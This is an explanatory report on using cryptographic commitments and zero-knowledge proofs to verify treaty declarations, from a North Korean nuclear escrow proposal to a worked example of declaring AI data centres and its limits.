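*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applied this method to a diplomatic deadlock. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks collapsed. The paper proposed that North Korea first hand over only the root of a hash tree, then reveal entries as the negotiations advanced.

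The tree has a leaf, or end node, for every point on a grid over the map. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, North Korea's grid has 151,200 points, spaced about 1.9 km apart from north to south and 1.4 km from east to west. A point's coordinates, written in binary, give an 18-step path from the root to its leaf, with 0 for one branch and 1 for the other. Each leaf contains a commitment either to a site or to the statement that no site is there. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would be of the second kind.

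Under this arrangement, if the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that leaf. If the site is on the list, the two sides schedule a later inspection. If it isn't, inspectors make a special visit to check that nothing forbidden is happening there. The risk of such a visit gives North Korea a reason to submit a complete list from the start.

The United States would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to start with those that were already known or less sensitive. Philippe and colleagues allow for either. They also suggest that North Korea freeze its inventories and agree not to move weapons between sites. Inspectors could tag what they found, and satellites could be used to look for movements.

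### One data centre, from commitment to inspection

Suppose Norland's grid has 2,500 rows and 4,000 columns. Each coordinate fits in 12 binary digits, so every path has 24 steps. Tarn Compute's data centre at 12 Mill Lane, Hafby, is in row 1,204, column 2,377. Norland writes its entry in two layers, as in the North Korean design:

| Layer | Contents | When Norland reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | A secret random number; a random number from Estmark; "Data centre in use, 12 Mill Lane, Hafby"; the hash of the inner layer | When Estmark names the square, or earlier if Norland chooses |
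| Inner | Another secret random number; "Hall B, 24,000 chips; Hall C, 16,000" | Shortly before an inspection |

Estmark's random number shows that Norland made the commitment after receiving that number. The inner layer needs its own secret number because Estmark could otherwise guess the chip counts.

1. **Commit.** Norland hashes the outer layer to make the leaf for Hafby. It does the same for its other 39 sites and writes "no data centre" in every remaining square, each with a new secret number. It calculates the root and gives that to Estmark.
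2. **Challenge.** Two years later, Estmark's analysts notice cooling equipment in Hafby and name the square.
3. **Open.** Norland reveals the outer layer and the 24 other hashes that Estmark needs to recalculate the root, which take up 768 bytes. If the result matches, Norland must have listed 12 Mill Lane two years ago.
4. **Inspect.** Norland reveals the inner layer. Estmark checks it against the hash in the outer layer, and inspectors count the chips in both halls.

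If the leaf had said "no data centre", Estmark could have demanded a special inspection, and finding the hall would have proved the declaration false.

The grid works badly for random checks because only one square in 250,000 contains a data centre. Norland could therefore also commit to a numbered list of its 40 sites. Estmark would pick a number, such as 17, and Norland would open both that entry and the matching square. Norland couldn't wait for Estmark's choice and then substitute a building that was in order. However, Estmark would learn how many sites there were.

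### Following items that move

A freeze on movement would be impractical for AI chips, which owners sell, replace and move between sites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a way to track items that move.

Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries recording its history. Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, it sends the other country a commitment to a new entry. The entry contains details such as the time, place and type of work, and the previous commitment, so the owner can't rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. The owner hashes each detail separately, so it can reveal a warhead's location without revealing, say, who handled it. Until the owner reveals the links, the other country can't tell which commitments concern the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

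With each update, the owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update follows the treaty's rules without revealing the data behind it. For example, it can show that a journey ended at a permitted place within a permitted time. If a blizzard delays a train for too long, the owner can't produce the usual proof and has to report and explain an exception.

The designers built a working prototype, and the project's team demonstrated a version to the State Department in 2023. Preparing a proof takes about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking it takes less than 25 milliseconds. At that speed, one server would need nearly three years to process separate updates for Tarn Compute's 40,000 chips. Norland could use more servers or record whole racks at a time. Perry says a hash function designed for such proofs would make them much faster.

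The design hides which warhead is at which place, but not the places where warheads may be, because both countries agree on those beforehand. To protect secret data centres, Norland would need a different proof, showing that the chips went to some site on its committed list without showing which. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle do this, and they could also show that the chip counts on the list add up to a published total.

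Opening one entry can reveal details of another. If an entry shows that a warhead was under repair at a certain base, and not in transit, the previous entry must list the same location. The timing of updates can also reveal information. If Estmark's satellites photograph lorries leaving a data centre just as Norland sends a batch of commitments, Estmark can guess which site the commitments concern.

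The warhead system also depends on the accuracy of each country's records. Perry argues that the United States and Russia already have strong reasons to keep these accurate, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous. A government hiding chips would have less to fear from a false stock list. Perry presents the system as a way to avoid intrusive inspections, but expects any treaty that used it to involve on-site inspections.

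### What commitments can't prevent

Norland could commit to "no data centre" in a square where it has 30,000 chips, and every cryptographic check would still succeed. Estmark could expose the lie only if it suspected that square. Commitments therefore deter cheating less at disguised sites than at sites that satellites or informants can find.

Norland could also list too many sites. Estmark can't see how many entries the grid contains, so Norland could mark thousands of empty squares as data centres and later build in one that was already listed. Under the North Korean proposal, a challenge to a listed site leads to a planned inspection instead of a special one, so this trick could give Norland more time. A proof that the list contained exactly 40 sites would largely prevent it.

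Estmark might misuse challenges to search for targets. If a map of suitable buildings narrowed the possible locations of Norland's disguised sites to 200 squares, Estmark could find every site that Norland had honestly listed with 200 challenges. A treaty would therefore have to limit the number of challenges. Estmark might also use them sparingly, since each one would show Norland what Estmark's intelligence services suspected.

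A data centre may operate for decades, and a hash function that is secure today may be broken in that time. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Each country may also suspect that the other's preferred function has a hidden flaw. Perry's design joins the results of an American function and a Russian one, so forging an entry would require breaking both. But a flaw in either function might still leak the hidden text. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that protect both secrecy and accuracy as long as one function remains secure.

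Norland also has to guard its own file of entries and secret numbers. A spy who stole the file would have every address and could confirm that the file was genuine by checking it against the root. If Norland lost the file, it could no longer prove anything about its list.

### When a state refuses to open its list

In this scheme the declaring state keeps its own list, whereas in an escrow a third party would usually hold it. The rival can't use the root to open the list. If Norland refuses a challenge, Estmark can't tell whether Norland is hiding a violation or fears an attack. Iran, for example, has withheld the precise location of its enrichment plant in Isfahan. An earlier commitment would have let the IAEA check that Iran hadn't changed the address, but Iran could still have refused to reveal it.

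Commitments limit the damage if an agreement fails early, because Estmark then has only the addresses that Norland has already opened. But if the process runs to the end, Estmark will have the whole list.

That is less of a problem for disarmament than for a limit on AI training. North Korea would have been giving up the weapons at its sites, so the addresses would have become less useful to an attacker as disarmament progressed. Under a limit on training, Norland's data centres would keep running, and each address Norland opened would remain a potential target.

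### Proposals for AI data centres

AI researchers have proposed using commitments to verify what happens inside data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. The devices would hash all data entering or leaving. An auditor could later challenge the operator to send the original data to a verification facility designed to keep that data private.

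*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar system, in which the operator keeps the records and the verifier holds only signed hashes. The verifier can demand a random sample. The operator then enters it into a secure environment that both sides trust to release only the agreed findings. Systems like these could protect a model or a customer's data, but they wouldn't hide the address, because somebody has to install the devices and check that every cable has one.

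Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a technical body would give the United States and China every register, declaration and inspection result it had, unfiltered. A country that joined would therefore disclose its whole list to both powers at once. With an escrow, it could make a binding declaration first and disclose the sites in stages.

Daley points to recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, though not in a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. He wants designers to test what an adversary could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. For a hidden list of data centres, that would mean testing how many sites Estmark could find with a limited number of challenges and good satellite images.
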